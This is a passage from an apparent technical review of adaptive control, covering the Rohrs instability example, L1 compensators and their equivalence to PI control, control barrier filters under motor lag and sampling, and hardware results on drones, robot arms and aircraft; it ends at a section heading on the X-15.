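At 16.1 rad/s, the real loop delays a sine wave by half a cycle, so corrections arrive with the wrong sign and reinforce the error. The drift comes instead from the disturbance, which causes the same ripple in both y and e, so the product of the two ripples has a positive average. The law therefore keeps lowering k_y even though the ripple contains no information about the machine. When the reference is constant, k_y falls at a rate of A²/4, averaged over a cycle, where A is the amplitude of the ripple in the measured output. With the 8 rad/s disturbance, that is about 0.08 per second at first, and k_y takes several minutes to reach −17. Halving the ripple makes the drift four times slower but does not stop it.

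For most of that time the output looks normal, with a small steady ripple, so an operator who watches only the tracking error gets no warning.

Karl Johan Åström, whose commentary accompanied the journal version, explained why the gains can drift. With a constant reference, every pair of gains on a line (here k_r = 0.5 − k_y) gives the correct steady output, so the data don't determine a unique pair. A varied reference can prevent this drift, but the variation must be mostly at low frequencies, because the 16.1 rad/s input also passes the usual test for sufficient variation and was destabilising. Åström also suggested monitoring the excitation and switching adaptation off when excitation is poor, on the rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

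The 1983 report concluded that the existing algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". But in the journal version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) were willing to accept these algorithms where a backup controller or some other "safety net" could guarantee stability.

### Repairs to the adaptive law

Control engineers responded by changing the adaptive law, but each change reduces accuracy or speed. The drone's law from the previous section, dθ̂/dt = −Γe with Γ = 20, is enough to illustrate this tradeoff.

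A dead zone stops adaptation while the tracking error is below a threshold, which the designer sets above the largest error that noise and ripple can cause. Ripple alone then can't make the estimate drift. However, a 5 cm threshold can leave the downdraught estimate wrong by 0.1 m/s indefinitely, and the designer needs a bound on the disturbance to choose the threshold.

Leakage, also called σ-modification, pulls the estimate back towards zero:

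dθ̂/dt = −Γe − σθ̂.

The leak pulls harder as the estimate grows, so a drift eventually stops. But it also pulls on a correct estimate. With σ = 1 per second and a steady downdraught of 1 m/s, the estimate settles at 0.91 m/s and the drone hovers 4.5 cm low. A variant called e-modification makes the leak proportional to the tracking error, so it fades when tracking is good.

Normalisation divides the update by 1 + m², where m measures the size of recent commands and motion. Omitted dynamics cause errors roughly in proportion to those signals, so the division limits how much they can change the estimate. It also slows adaptation in violent manoeuvres, when fast adaptation may matter most. At m = 3, the update is ten times slower than it would be without normalisation. Normalisation slows the drift caused by steady ripple but doesn't stop it, so designers usually combine it with one of the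 other repairs. In 1990, researchers were still arguing over whether the proofs for normalised laws guarantee a fixed tolerance for omitted dynamics. *Reply to 'Comments on the robust stability analysis of adaptive controllers'* (1990) defends the proofs.

Projection, which the compensator already uses, keeps the gains inside a chosen range. In the Rohrs example, a lower limit of −5 on k_y would stop the drift well short of −17. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use projection in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear machines with a fully measured state, from any starting state. The designer still needs to know roughly which gains keep the machine stable when the omitted dynamics are present.

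Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues argue in *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (2011) that leakage and its variants stop the drift but leave a more basic fault, which is that nothing in these designs limits the bandwidth of the control loop. They propose the L1 filter to limit it.

### The L1 compensator as a proportional-integral controller

With very fast estimation, the L1 compensator turns into something much older. For the drone, dx/dt = u + d, and the command is u = π(x) + a. A perfectly fast estimator reports whatever motion the command does not explain:

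d̂ = dx/dt − u.

Putting this into the filter equation da/dt = −ω(a + d̂) gives

da/dt = −ω(dx/dt − π(x)),

because the adaptive command a cancels. Integrating from the start of the flight,

a = −ω(x − x₀ − ∫π(x)dt).

The unknown error no longer appears. The bracketed term is the gap between where the drone is and where it would be if it had moved exactly as the policy commanded, and the compensator acts to reduce that gap with gain ω.

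If the policy is the simple baseline −λz, where z is the height above the target and the drone starts on target, the whole command becomes

u = −(λ + ω)z − λω∫z dt.

This is a proportional-integral (PI) controller, the most common type in industry. It responds to the current error with gain λ + ω and to the accumulated error with gain λω. Its closed-loop rates are λ and ω, the same two rates as in the earlier formula for the drone's sag.

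### How much delay the loop can tolerate

Since the limiting controller is linear, standard methods give its delay margin, the longest pure delay that leaves the loop stable. This equals the phase margin in radians divided by the gain crossover frequency, where the loop gain is 1. For λ = 2 and ω = 10, the crossover frequency is 12.1 rad/s and the phase margin is 1.43 rad, so the delay margin is 1.43/12.1 = 0.118 s.

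| Compensator | Proportional gain | Integral gain | Largest sag in a sudden 1 m/s downdraught | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 50 cm | 785 ms |
| ω = 10 rad/s | 12 | 20 | 6.7 cm | 118 ms |
| ω = 50 rad/s | 52 | 100 | 1.7 cm | 29 ms |

Motor lag and computer delay can use up this margin on real hardware. A motor time constant of 33 ms, the slower of the two that Pan and colleagues report, reduces the margin to 94 ms at ω = 10 and to 19 ms at ω = 50. A computer that runs at 50 Hz and issues each command one step after the measurement adds about 30 ms of delay, 20 ms from the step and the equivalent of 10 ms from holding each command until the next. That exceeds the 19 ms margin, so a drone with this motor and computer would be unstable at ω = 50.

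The margin also depends on the policy's gain. Raising a learned policy's gain on height errors from 2 to 8 per second cuts the margin at ω = 10 from 118 to 72 ms. A trained network's gain can be much higher in some states than in others, so an engineer should calculate the margin at the highest gain the machine is likely to encounter.

Hovakimyan and colleagues express the limit as an available bandwidth, the range of frequencies over which the model's relative error stays below 100 per cent. If the model omits only a pure delay of 20 ms, that range ends at about 52 rad/s. The range depends on the machine and the model, so tuning the compensator cannot extend it.

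### The dispute over L1 control

The PI equivalence is central to a long argument about whether L1 control is adaptive at all. *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1–“Adaptive” Control* (Ortega and Panteley, 2014) proves a version that does not need infinitely fast estimation. The result covers linear systems with one input, a measured state and unknown constant coefficients. Under any estimation law, the L1 command equals a PI controller's command plus a disturbance proportional to the estimation error. With the standard estimator, this disturbance tends to zero if the state stays bounded.

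The PI gains depend only on numbers the designer chose, so an engineer could have built that controller without an estimator. In ordinary adaptive control, the ideal controller depends on the unknown parameters, which is why they have to be estimated. Ortega and Panteley also prove that if the PI controller fails to stabilise the machine, the L1 controller fails too. For an unstable machine, the filter has to be fast, which conflicts with the advice to limit its bandwidth for robustness. In a companion paper, *L1–“Adaptive” Control Always Converges to a Linear PI Control*, they accept that the architecture differs from classical adaptive control but deny that it is new. They also cite a 2012 proof by van Heusden and Dumont that the output-feedback version of L1 is not adaptive either.

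Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues (2014), in *L1-Adaptive Control*, dispute the performance claims made for L1. They find that adding the L1 filter to a standard adaptive controller worsens the bounds on performance and robustness for a simple system with a measured state. They also warn that very high adaptation rates make the equations numerically stiff and the controller less robust to unmodelled dynamics. *What is L1 adaptive control* calls some published comparisons in favour of L1 misleading and notes that adaptive control already used filters before L1.

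Hovakimyan's group does not deny the equivalence. In a 2011 abstract quoted by Ortega and Panteley, the group wrote that L1 controllers "approximate an implementable non-adaptive linear controller". The group also showed in the 2011 article that the L1 reference system has the structure of a disturbance observer. In *Comparison of architectures and robustness of model reference adaptive controllers* (2014), Kharisov, Hovakimyan and Åström concede that when the only unknown is a disturbance at the input, the closed loop is linear and "adaptive" may be the wrong word.

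Hovakimyan's undated *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control* defends the design on other grounds. It describes the L1 controller for a known linear machine as a PI controller changed so that the integrator acts on the prediction error and a low-pass filter follows it. These changes separate estimation from control, as described earlier, and so permit the fast adaptation that Hovakimyan calls the main benefit.

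The group's one-state example, dx/dt = −x + u + σ with an unknown disturbance σ, supports this defence against unfiltered controllers that adapt fast. With an adaptation rate of 1,000 and no filter, the loop tolerates a delay of only 1 ms. A filter with ω = 10 raises that to 128 ms. But at an adaptation rate of 1, the unfiltered loop already tolerates more than a second, and the filter adds very little. The filter is therefore valuable mainly because the design requires fast adaptation, which the critics consider unnecessary.

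For a linear machine, the critics have the stronger argument, since a well-tuned PI controller gives the same result and has fewer ways to fail. Their theorems do not cover a drone with nonlinear dynamics and a neural network as its baseline controller. In that case, the same algebra produces a nonlinear controller with integral action, which the L1 method supplies without a separate design. The tube theorem also still holds, because it does not assume that the estimates converge or that the controller is truly adaptive. An assessor should treat the compensator as a high-gain feedback loop, which needs a delay margin like any other.

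The PI limit can also make the loop look safer than it is. Hovakimyan and colleagues point out that it does not predict the gain margin, the factor by which the machine's response to commands can exceed the model's. The margin is infinite in the limit, but tends to 2 in the example they plot. For the drone with a fast gradient estimator, the margin is about 1 + c/ω, where c is the rate at which the predictor's errors decay. With c = 1 and ω = 10, the estimator's fast oscillation would grow if the motors were just over 10 per cent stronger than the model assumes. Raising c to 10 increases the margin to 2.

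### A barrier filter with slow motors

Lag can defeat a safety filter even when the air is still and the model has no other error. Take the nominal filter u ≥ −αx with α = 5 per second and a motor lag of 0.1 s. The drone starts at rest 1 m above the floor, and the policy always asks for a faster descent than the filter allows, so the command is always −5x. The height then obeys

0.1 d²x/dt² + dx/dt + 5x = 0,

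and the solution is

x(t) = exp(−5t)(cos 5t + sin 5t).

The drone reaches the floor after 0.47 s and is 4.3 cm below it at 0.63 s. The filter's condition holds throughout, but it limits only the commanded climb rate. Near the floor, the drone is still descending at a rate that the filter permitted a tenth of a second earlier.

A fixed safety margin is an unreliable cure because the dip is proportional to the starting height. From 10 m, the same equations give 43 cm. The lasting cure is to make the motion non-oscillatory, which requires

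4ατ ≤ 1.

In the example, 4ατ is 2. When 4ατ ≤ 1, the drone stays above the floor under any policy, provided that its initial descent rate is at most its height divided by 2τ. To see why, let p be the larger root of τp² − p + α = 0, which is real exactly when 4ατ ≤ 1. The filter condition then implies that v + px can shrink no faster than exponentially, so if it starts non-negative, it stays non-negative, and the descent rate never exceeds p times the height.

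An engineer who knows only an upper limit on the lag can use that limit in the condition. For τ = 0.1 s, α can be at most 2.5 per second. At that value, the fixed worst-case filter for downdraughts of up to 1 m/s keeps the drone at least 40 cm up in still air, compared with 20 cm at α = 5 per second. If the motor lag is 33 ms, α can be as high as 7.5 per second.

If the lag is well known and the true climb rate is measurable, the designer can add v to the state and use a chain of barriers, as for constraints that the command affects only later. The filter becomes

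u ≥ v − τ((α₁ + α₂)v + α₁α₂x),

which works for any positive α₁ and α₂ as long as the motors can deliver the command. This recovers the faster approach to the floor, but the guarantee now depends on the value of τ.

### High adaptation gains in safety filters

Adaptive barrier filters have a further reason to disturb the omitted dynamics. Their proofs require a minimum adaptation gain, which rises as the initial margin shrinks. Mirtaba and Cohen (2026), in *High Order Tuners for Adaptive Safety of Robotic Systems*, note that large gains can excite unmodelled dynamics, amplify noise and saturate actuators. They pass the estimate through a low-pass filter before the safety filter uses it:

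dν/dt = the usual cautious update with gain Γ,

dθ̂/dt = βΓ(ν − θ̂).

To compensate for the delay in θ̂, the safety filter adds a margin of (2/β)‖ψ‖², where ψ measures how strongly the unknown parameters affect the barrier's rate of change.

For the drone, ψ has size 1. The margin is 2/β and the filter's bandwidth is βΓ, so their product is always 2Γ. With Γ = 20 and a bandwidth of 20 rad/s, the additional margin is 2 m/s, twice what a fixed worst-case filter needs. Reducing it to 0.1 m/s requires a bandwidth of 400 rad/s, which provides hardly any smoothing. The method is more promising when the parameters matter only in part of the safe set, because the margin disappears wherever ψ is zero. Mirtaba and Cohen's evidence comes from simulations. The smoother estimate reduces the risk from motor lag, but their theorem doesn't cover that lag because it assumes matched parametric error.

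They also extend the method to robot arms, where the controller tracks a safe reference velocity. This version needs no acceleration measurements.

### When no safe command exists

The barrier theorem assumes that every state has a permitted command that meets the condition. This assumption can fail when motor strength is limited. Suppose the drone's command is an upward acceleration of at most 1.5 m/s², and the barrier limits its descent rate to twice its height. At 1 m, the filter allows the drone to descend at 2 m/s. Staying within the limit from there takes an upward acceleration of 4 m/s², so the quadratic program has no solution, and the drone hits the floor at 1 m/s even at full power.

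Programmers often let the filter violate the condition, with a penalty on the size of the violation, so that the software always returns a command. This keeps the program from crashing, but the safety proof no longer applies.

The sound fix is to choose a barrier that respects the actuator limit. A drone with maximum braking deceleration a can stop before reaching the floor from height x only if its descent rate is at most √(2ax). With a = 1.5 m/s², the maximum descent rate at a height of 1 m is 1.7 m/s. If model error includes an unknown downward acceleration of up to 1 m/s², only 0.5 m/s² of braking is certain to be available, and the maximum rate falls to 1 m/s. If identification narrows the unknown acceleration to at most 0.5 m/s², the maximum rate rises to 1.4 m/s. In this example, adaptation lets the drone descend faster as well as fly closer to the floor.

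Liu and colleagues build the input limits into their definition of a discrete-time barrier, which requires a permitted command at every state in the operating region. Their theorem then guarantees that the ideal filter, which knows the true parameters, always has a solution. They leave finding such a barrier to the designer. They also show that if the state is already unsafe, for instance after a disturbance larger than the bound, the filter drives it back towards the safe set.

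A compensator beneath the filter uses the same motors that the filter relies on to avoid obstacles. If the drone can climb at no more than 1.5 m/s, cancelling a 1 m/s downdraught leaves 0.5 m/s for avoiding the floor. The filter should therefore check the total command after compensation is added. As with overrides, the predictor should receive the command after all limits are applied.

### Slow sampling

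A computer holds each command until the next sample, while the continuous-time proof assumes that it corrects the command continuously. In still air, with u = −αx held for a time T, the height after one step is

x(next) = (1 − αT)x.

The drone stays above the floor only if αT ≤ 1. With α = 5 and a sampling interval T of 0.25 s, a drone 1 m above the floor receives a command of −5 m/s, holds it for the whole interval and ends 25 cm below the floor. Liu and colleagues require α(r) to be less than r, which is the same rule for a general barrier.

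At 100 samples a second, αT is only 0.05, so sampling alone rarely causes trouble on a fast machine. It matters more when there is also motor lag, because both affect the same descent. Meeting αT ≤ 1 and 4ατ ≤ 1 separately does not guarantee that the drone is safe with sampling and lag together, so the engineer should check the sampled model with the motor included.

### Errors in the measured state

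Most of these theorems also assume that the controller knows the exact state. A real filter evaluates the barrier at an estimate x̂, and the proof breaks because the condition may hold at x̂ but fail at the true state. If the estimate is always within ε of the truth, a stricter condition restores the proof:

∇h(x̂)·(f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) − a − b‖u‖ ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

The constants a and b are ε times bounds on how fast the terms of the barrier condition change with the state. For the drone above a floor, b is zero and the filter reduces to u ≥ −α(x̂ − ε), so if the height error can be as large as 2 cm, the filter adds a 2 cm margin above the floor.

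Around a curved obstacle, b is positive because the direction away from the obstacle depends on where the robot is. A stronger command therefore also increases the margin it has to overcome. If b exceeds the size of ∇h(x̂)g(x̂), a stronger command never helps, and the filter may have no solution even if motor output is unlimited.

This condition can also block passages that are wide enough for the robot. *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, a Delft master's thesis (van Dolderen, 2025), makes the margin depend on location. The method replaces the single value of ε with the estimator's reported error bound at the current position. It also divides the workspace into cells, samples pairs of points in each cell to measure how steeply the barrier terms change, and uses only the cells that the robot can reach within two steps. When the robot gets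 stuck near a gap, a supervisor discards the steepest samples and lowers the speed limit.

In simulations with a wheeled robot, this reduced conservatism by up to 68.5 per cent compared with the uniform margin, and the robot passed through narrow gaps without collisions. The worst-case guarantee applies only when the supervisor discards no samples, so it is lost in the narrow gaps where the margin obstructs the robot. Even with every sample included, a finite set of pairs can miss the steepest part of a cell. An engineer who needs the guarantee should calculate the slopes analytically or add an allowance for what the samples miss.

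Smoothing the measurements lowers ε, but it adds lag, which reduces the compensator's delay margin. A velocity filter with a 20 ms time constant affects the loop much as a slower motor would.

### Structural flexing

A frame that bends adds a resonance, a frequency at which small commands cause large vibrations. If the damping ratio is ζ, the frame amplifies a command at its resonant frequency Ω by a factor of about 1/(2ζ), and the vibration lags the command by a quarter of a cycle. Height is the integral of climb rate, which adds another quarter-cycle of lag. The vibration therefore appears in the height measurement half a cycle behind the command, with its sign reversed, and the controller reinforces it.

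For the fast L1 loop, stability then requires roughly

λ + ω < 2ζΩ.

Suppose the sensor sits on an arm that vibrates at 20 Hz, or 126 rad/s, with a damping ratio of 0.02. The right side is 5 per second, so with λ = 2 the bandwidth ω must stay below about 3 rad/s. The delay calculation alone would have allowed 50 rad/s with a short enough delay. A stiffer arm that vibrates at 60 Hz raises the limit on ω to about 13 rad/s. A notch filter, which removes a narrow band of frequencies from the command, can raise the limit further. However, the filter adds lag below the notch and fails if the resonance moves, as when the drone picks up a load.

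Rohrs and colleagues also replaced the fast dynamics in their example with a slower, less damped pair of poles. A disturbance of 0.1 sin 8t, a fifth of the earlier amplitude, then destabilized the system about as quickly. The gain drifted more slowly under the smaller disturbance, but it had less far to go before the loop became unstable.

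## Results on robots, drones and aircraft

Hardware tests check the theory as well as the controller, because real machines have motor lag, delay and vibration that most of the theorems leave out. A direct test of a safety guarantee would compute a bound in advance, state a constraint and count how often the machine violated that constraint. Most of the tests below report tracking error, reward or task success instead, and most of the controllers that flew on real aircraft had no learned component.

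### Compensators under reinforcement-learned policies

The first paper by Cheng and colleagues, from 2021, contains only simulations. One task is to swing up a pole hinged to a cart and balance it. The policy came from PILCO, a reinforcement learning method that fits a Gaussian-process model to recorded motion and optimises the policy against it. With the L1 compensator added, the policy still succeeded consistently when the cart was six times heavier than in training, or the pole a third as long. In ten further tests with random changes to both masses and the pole's length, the compensated policy failed in two, both with large changes to the pole's mass, which cause unmatched error.

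Their simulated quadrotor is weaker evidence about learned policies, because its commands came from trajectory optimisation on the exact nominal equations and nothing in that controller was learned. Some of the conditions were also extreme, with the drone's mass multiplied by up to five. Hovering at five times the mass takes five times the normal hovering thrust, and the racing drone described below can produce thrust of only about 4.5 times its own weight.

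Cheng and colleagues ran the hardware tests in the 2022 paper on a Pendubot, a two-link arm with a motor at the shoulder and a free joint at the elbow. The policy has to swing both links from hanging to upright and balance them there. They compared a PILCO policy, a policy trained with soft actor-critic (SAC, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that needs no model) and a SAC policy trained with domain randomisation. They weakened the motor in software, added weights to the second link, or attached a rubber band to the elbow. The table shows when each policy completed the task.

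| Change to the arm | PILCO | SAC | SAC with randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | with or without compensator | with or without | with or without |
| Motor at 50% strength | only with compensator | only with | with or without |
| 270 g added | with or without | with or without | with or without |
| Motor at 60%, 90 g added | only with | only with | with or without |
| Motor at 50%, 450 g added | only with | neither | only with |
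| Rubber band | only with | only with | with or without |

The compensator raised PILCO's successes from two out of six to six out of six, and SAC's from two to five. It did no visible harm when nothing was wrong with the arm.

Most of this improvement was in handling matched error. Both the weak motor and the rubber band cause matched error. The band pulls on the elbow, whose position depends only on the angle of the first link, so the pull has the same effect as a torque from the shoulder motor. The added weights also cause unmatched error, but 270 g alone did not make any policy fail, even without the compensator.

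The compensator also succeeded without cancelling the whole error. At the settings used in most of these runs, its estimator returns only 47 per cent of a constant error, as calculated earlier. If a motor is at half strength and the command is steady, this partial correction raises the motor's effective strength from 50 to about 65 per cent, which was apparently enough for the arm to swing up.

The table gives one outcome for each combination, not a success rate over repeated attempts, so a borderline policy could have passed or failed by luck. The task had no safety constraint. Cheng and colleagues do not calculate the value of their estimation-error bound for the arm.

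### Comparison with domain randomisation

The randomised policy passed five of the six hardware tests without a compensator, as many as the ordinary SAC policy passed with one. The randomised policy with a compensator was the only SAC combination to pass all six. These results support using randomisation and a compensator together, and give little reason to prefer one to the other.

The compensator's advantage was clearer in simulations of the same arm. Cheng and colleagues had trained the randomised policy with motor strengths between 50 and 100 per cent and link masses up to four times their normal values. When they reduced motor strength to 30 per cent, the randomised policy's performance fell sharply, while that of the ordinary policy with a compensator fell only slightly. Widening the training range to include motor strengths down to 30 per cent and masses up to six times normal made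 the randomised policies perform worse, even when the researchers allowed them more torque.

The comparison is somewhat uneven. The researchers used the best of five randomised policies, and that policy had a torque limit of 6 newton-metres in training, compared with 4 for the ordinary one. The randomised policy also took many more training episodes, but it needed no nominal model while running.

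Randomisation also made the compensator harder to tune. The randomised policy reacted more strongly to errors, and on the unmodified arm the researchers had to lower the filter bandwidth from 150 to 100 rad/s to prevent large vibrations near the upright position. This fits the earlier calculation that a higher policy gain reduces the loop's delay margin.

### When the nominal model is also learned

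The Pendubot's compensator used equations written by an engineer. *Robust Model Based Reinforcement Learning Using L1 Adaptive Control* (Sung, Karumanchi and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for them. In model-based reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to predict the next change in state from the current state and command, and the algorithm uses those predictions to improve the policy. The same network can also supply the compensator's nominal model.

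The difficulty is that the compensator needs a model in which the command enters linearly, as in f(x) + g(x)u. A network with that structure failed to learn HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Sung and colleagues therefore train an unrestricted network f̂ and approximate it around a recent command ū:

f̂(x, u) ≈ f̂(x, ū) + (∂f̂/∂u)(u − ū),

where the derivative is taken at ū. The approximation is linear in u but still nonlinear in x. When it differs from the full network by more than a tolerance ε, the program makes a new approximation around the current command.

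The theorem assumes a known bound on the network's prediction error. After the first sampling interval, the error in the compensator's estimate is at most 2ε plus a term that shrinks with the sampling time. The theorem does not bound how far the robot strays. Reducing ε towards zero makes the model change very frequently, which compromises the robustness that the compensator is supposed to add.

The tests used five simulated robots, with and without random noise in the commands or measurements. The compensator raised the average reward in 14 of the 15 combinations of robot and noise condition. Some gains were large compared with the variation between training runs. With noisy commands, the average reward rose from −105 to the maximum of zero for a pendulum, and from 259 ± 114 to 323 ± 5 for a swimming robot. Other gains were much less certain, such as HalfCheetah's rise from 1,920 ± 932 to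 2,516 ± 1,216.

The improvement probably comes more from correcting the learned model's persistent errors than from cancelling the noise. If the noise is independent from one step to the next, an estimate of the last disturbance contains no information about the next one. The compensator may also improve the training data, since in most cases the best results came from running it during training as well as testing. A higher reward does not show that a robot stayed within a constraint, and these tests involved no hardware.

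### Policies that learn to adapt

Other researchers train the policy itself to adapt. In rapid motor adaptation, one network outputs commands and another estimates the machine's current conditions from its recent motion. Zhao, Tagliabue and How (2023), in *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust, Adaptive Policies using Tube MPC-Guided Data Augmentation*, note that earlier researchers had used this method to control four-legged and two-legged robots, robot hands and drones, with policies trained by reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues instead train the policy to imitate a robust predictive controller.

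The expert repeatedly plans one second ahead and keeps the planned states far enough inside the constraints for a tube to fit around them. A simple feedback rule keeps the machine in that tube and also supplies training data. At each step, the method picks extra states inside the tube and uses the rule to compute the right command for each one, so the learner sees many off-path states without another run of the expert. This addresses the compounding errors of ordinary behaviour cloning.

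Training has two stages. In the first, the policy receives a compressed description of the true conditions, such as the drone's mass and the force of the wind. In the second, a separate network learns to infer that description from the last 400 states and commands. The whole process takes about 1.3 hours.

Zhao and colleagues tested the adaptive policy on a simulated six-motor drone. They applied a 6-newton wind force, about half the drone's weight and 36 per cent more than any force in training. In the windy part of the flight, the drone settled less than 10 cm off its path with the adaptive policy, but was 50 cm off with an earlier non-adaptive policy. The table gives average position errors on two paths over 30 simulated cases each.

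| Controller | Heart-shaped path | Figure-eight path |
|---|---|---|
| Expert that knows the true conditions | 5.8 cm | 10.4 cm |
| Robust predictive controller with disturbance observer | 12.5 cm | 16.3 cm |
| Non-adaptive learned policy | 27.8 cm | 32.2 cm |
| Adaptive learned policy | 11.0 cm | 17.5 cm |

The adaptive policy was about as accurate as the predictive controller with an observer, and it needed 0.8 milliseconds per command, compared with 19 for the predictive controller. This difference in speed matters on a small drone with a weak computer.

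Zhao and colleagues also checked for violations of limits on the state and motors, which few of the other studies did. With the extra data from the tube, policies learned to avoid all violations in less than half the training time and with a fifth of the demonstrations. However, they ran these checks after the first stage, when the policy still received the true conditions. For the finished policy, which has to infer the conditions, they reported position errors, not violations.

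The tube applies to the expert, whose equations are linearised around hovering, and the tube's size is an estimate from random simulations. It does not provide a guarantee for the network. A proof for the network would also need bounds on its imitation error and on the error of the inferred conditions.

### A compensator on a small quadrotor

The most varied hardware tests of the L1 compensator used a hand-designed controller. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2021) flew an early version on a small commercial drone and reported in *L1 Adaptive Augmentation for Geometric Tracking Control of Quadrotors* that the compensator made tracking errors five times smaller on average. In the later L1Quad experiments, Wu and colleagues tested a 0.63 kg quadrotor under eleven kinds of disturbance, with the same settings throughout.

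With a quarter of one propeller missing, the drone oscillated in hover without the compensator and crashed while flying a slow circle. The compensator let it fly the circle with a typical error of 4.5 cm. In another test, the researchers hung weights under one motor while the drone hovered. The table compares the baseline controller with the compensator and with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which also corrects persistent errors.

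| Hanging weight | Baseline only | Baseline with compensator | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 g | 4.4 cm | 0.4 cm | 0.3 cm |
| 200 g | 12.5 cm | 0.4 cm | 0.6 cm |
| 300 g | crash | 0.7 cm | 2.0 cm |

These are the errors after the drone had settled. The PID controller reached about the same accuracy with the lighter weights but took longer to reach it. Under PID control, the drone also crashed in some of the fastest flights with a heavy weight swinging on a cord.

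These results do not settle the dispute over whether L1 control is a PI controller under another name, because the critics' claim concerns a PI controller as fast as the L1 compensator, and the experiment did not include one. By the algebra in the previous section, a compensator with a bandwidth of 30 rad/s on a 0.62 kg drone adds a velocity gain of about 19 newtons per m/s near hover. The PID controller in the experiment kept the baseline's vertical velocity gain of 1.1.

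A drone test with an artificial thrust error, the sum of two sine waves, supports an earlier warning about known regressors. A conventional adaptive controller that knew the waves' exact frequencies and timing tracked better than the L1 compensator, which needed no formula for the error. But the conventional controller's tracking error rose noticeably when the frequencies were wrong by 4.5 per cent or the timing by a sixteenth of a cycle, and the drone crashed when the timing was wrong by an eighth of a cycle.

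The test closest to a safety constraint was a flight through a transparent tunnel, 60 cm wide and 60 cm high, where the drone's own airflow disturbed its flight. With the compensator, the drone stayed within 3 cm of its path. With the baseline or the PID controller, its largest error was about 9 cm. The propeller tips reach roughly 17 cm from the drone's centre, so even that error would have left a few centimetres to the walls, and the drone did not need the compensator to avoid a collision.

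Wu and colleagues go too far in saying that the small errors validate their tube theorem, because the paper gives no numerical radius to compare the errors with. The proof also assumes exact measurements and ignores motor dynamics, while the real drone received position updates over Wi-Fi 50 times a second. The flights show that the controller worked under these conditions, but not that a bound computed beforehand would have held.

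### Payloads and racing

A predictive controller depends heavily on its model because it plans commands by simulating the machine's future motion. In *Performance, Precision, and Payloads*, Hanover, Foehn and colleagues (2021) put an L1 compensator beneath a predictive controller on a 750 g racing quadrotor. Neither part was learned. When they added 450 g without changing the model, the drone flew more than 35 cm from the commanded height under the predictive controller alone, but with the compensator the height error settled below 1 cm. In front of a strong fan, the compensator reduced the error substantially but did not restore normal accuracy.

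One of the comparison controllers used a learned model, Gaussian processes fitted to earlier flight data, to predict air drag. The drones flew circles of 5 m radius at up to 10 m/s, and the table lists the root-mean-square position error at the slowest and fastest speeds.

| Controller | 2.5 m/s | 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive control with learned drag model | 10.9 cm | 20.3 cm |
| Predictive control with simple drag model | 7.0 cm | 22.3 cm |
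| The same, with corrections from measured acceleration | 3.8 cm | 4.8 cm |
| Simple drag model with L1 compensator | 1.6 cm | 4.7 cm |

On these flights, fast feedback was far more useful than a better model learned in advance. The feedback does not have to be L1, though. The method based on measured acceleration did as well as the L1 compensator at 10 m/s, and slightly better on a racing course with speeds up to 19.4 m/s. But when the drone carried a 100 g weight on a cord at 11.9 m/s, the method's error was about 50% larger than the compensator's.

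Hanover and colleagues warn that the total command may exceed the motors' limits, because the predictive controller plans within those limits but the compensator then adds its own command. Adaptation also cannot supply thrust that the motors lack. In simulation, flying a circle at 10 m/s with a 660 g payload required more thrust than the motors could produce, and the vehicle crashed with every controller. The paper gives no bound on the tracking error.

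### Learned regressors in strong wind

The learned part of a controller can also describe the form of the model error. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, assume that the aerodynamic forces in different winds are combinations of the same few functions of the drone's state. A neural network learns these functions from 12 minutes of flight data. In flight, an adaptive law adjusts only their coefficients.

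The network supplies the regressors and the adaptive law estimates the parameters, so the designer doesn't have to guess the formula. That guess caused the crash in the sine-wave test. There are also few parameters to estimate, so the controller can respond quickly when the wind changes.

O'Connell and colleagues flew their drone in a wind tunnel at wind speeds of up to 12.1 m/s, and its tracking errors were substantially smaller than those under leading nonlinear and adaptive controllers. They also prove exponential stability, which limits the effect of the errors that remain. This proof makes the design better supported than an adaptive policy trained end to end. However, the guarantee covers only tracking, and the size of the remaining error depends on how well functions learned from 12 minutes of flight data describe winds not in that data.

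### Later work and adaptive safety filters

More recent work adapts the policy itself during flight. The 2025 system of Pan and colleagues keeps refining a model of the drone as it flies and retrains the policy on that model within about five seconds. They report hovering errors up to 81 per cent smaller than those of a predictive controller with an L1 compensator. But a policy that can change in flight is harder to certify, because its gain can change, which would also change the delay margin.

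There is much less hardware evidence for adaptive barrier filters than for compensators. In the tests described earlier, the filters by Taylor and Ames, Lopez and colleagues, Cohen and Belta, and Fisher and colleagues ran only in simulation, as did the one in the 2026 fixed-wing study. Two exceptions are the filters tested on wheeled robots by Emam and colleagues and on a four-legged robot in *Safe Adaptive Control With Vanishing Conservativeness for Robotic Systems With Unknown Dynamics*. The four-legged robot had to avoid obstacles, which make a constraint violation easy to see.

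Most of the flight time has been with compensators, although the theorems that deal most directly with safety are for barrier filters.

### Larger aircraft

L1 control has also been tested on aircraft flown by human pilots. In 2010, researchers from NASA and Hovakimyan's group reported tests on AirSTAR, a remotely piloted jet model of an airliner at 5.5 per cent scale. NASA built it to study conditions too dangerous for a full-size airliner, such as a loss of stability. A pilot on the ground flew set tasks while the controller was meant to keep the aircraft's response consistent.

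The L1 controller next flew on Calspan's Learjet, a crewed aircraft whose flight computer can make it handle like a different aircraft. The controller ran as a stability augmentation system, which modifies the pilot's commands to give a steadier response. The evaluation, published in 2017, covered flying and handling qualities in normal and degraded configurations. A safety pilot could take over if the controller went wrong.

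Wu and colleagues cite both programmes as successful validations of L1 control, and Sung and colleagues cite them as evidence of its reliability. The programmes show that a fast adaptive controller can work on a real aircraft with a pilot. But neither controller included a learned policy, and a learned policy may respond to an unusual state far less sensibly than a test pilot. Good handling also doesn't show that an aircraft stayed within a certified tube.

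### The loss of an X-15

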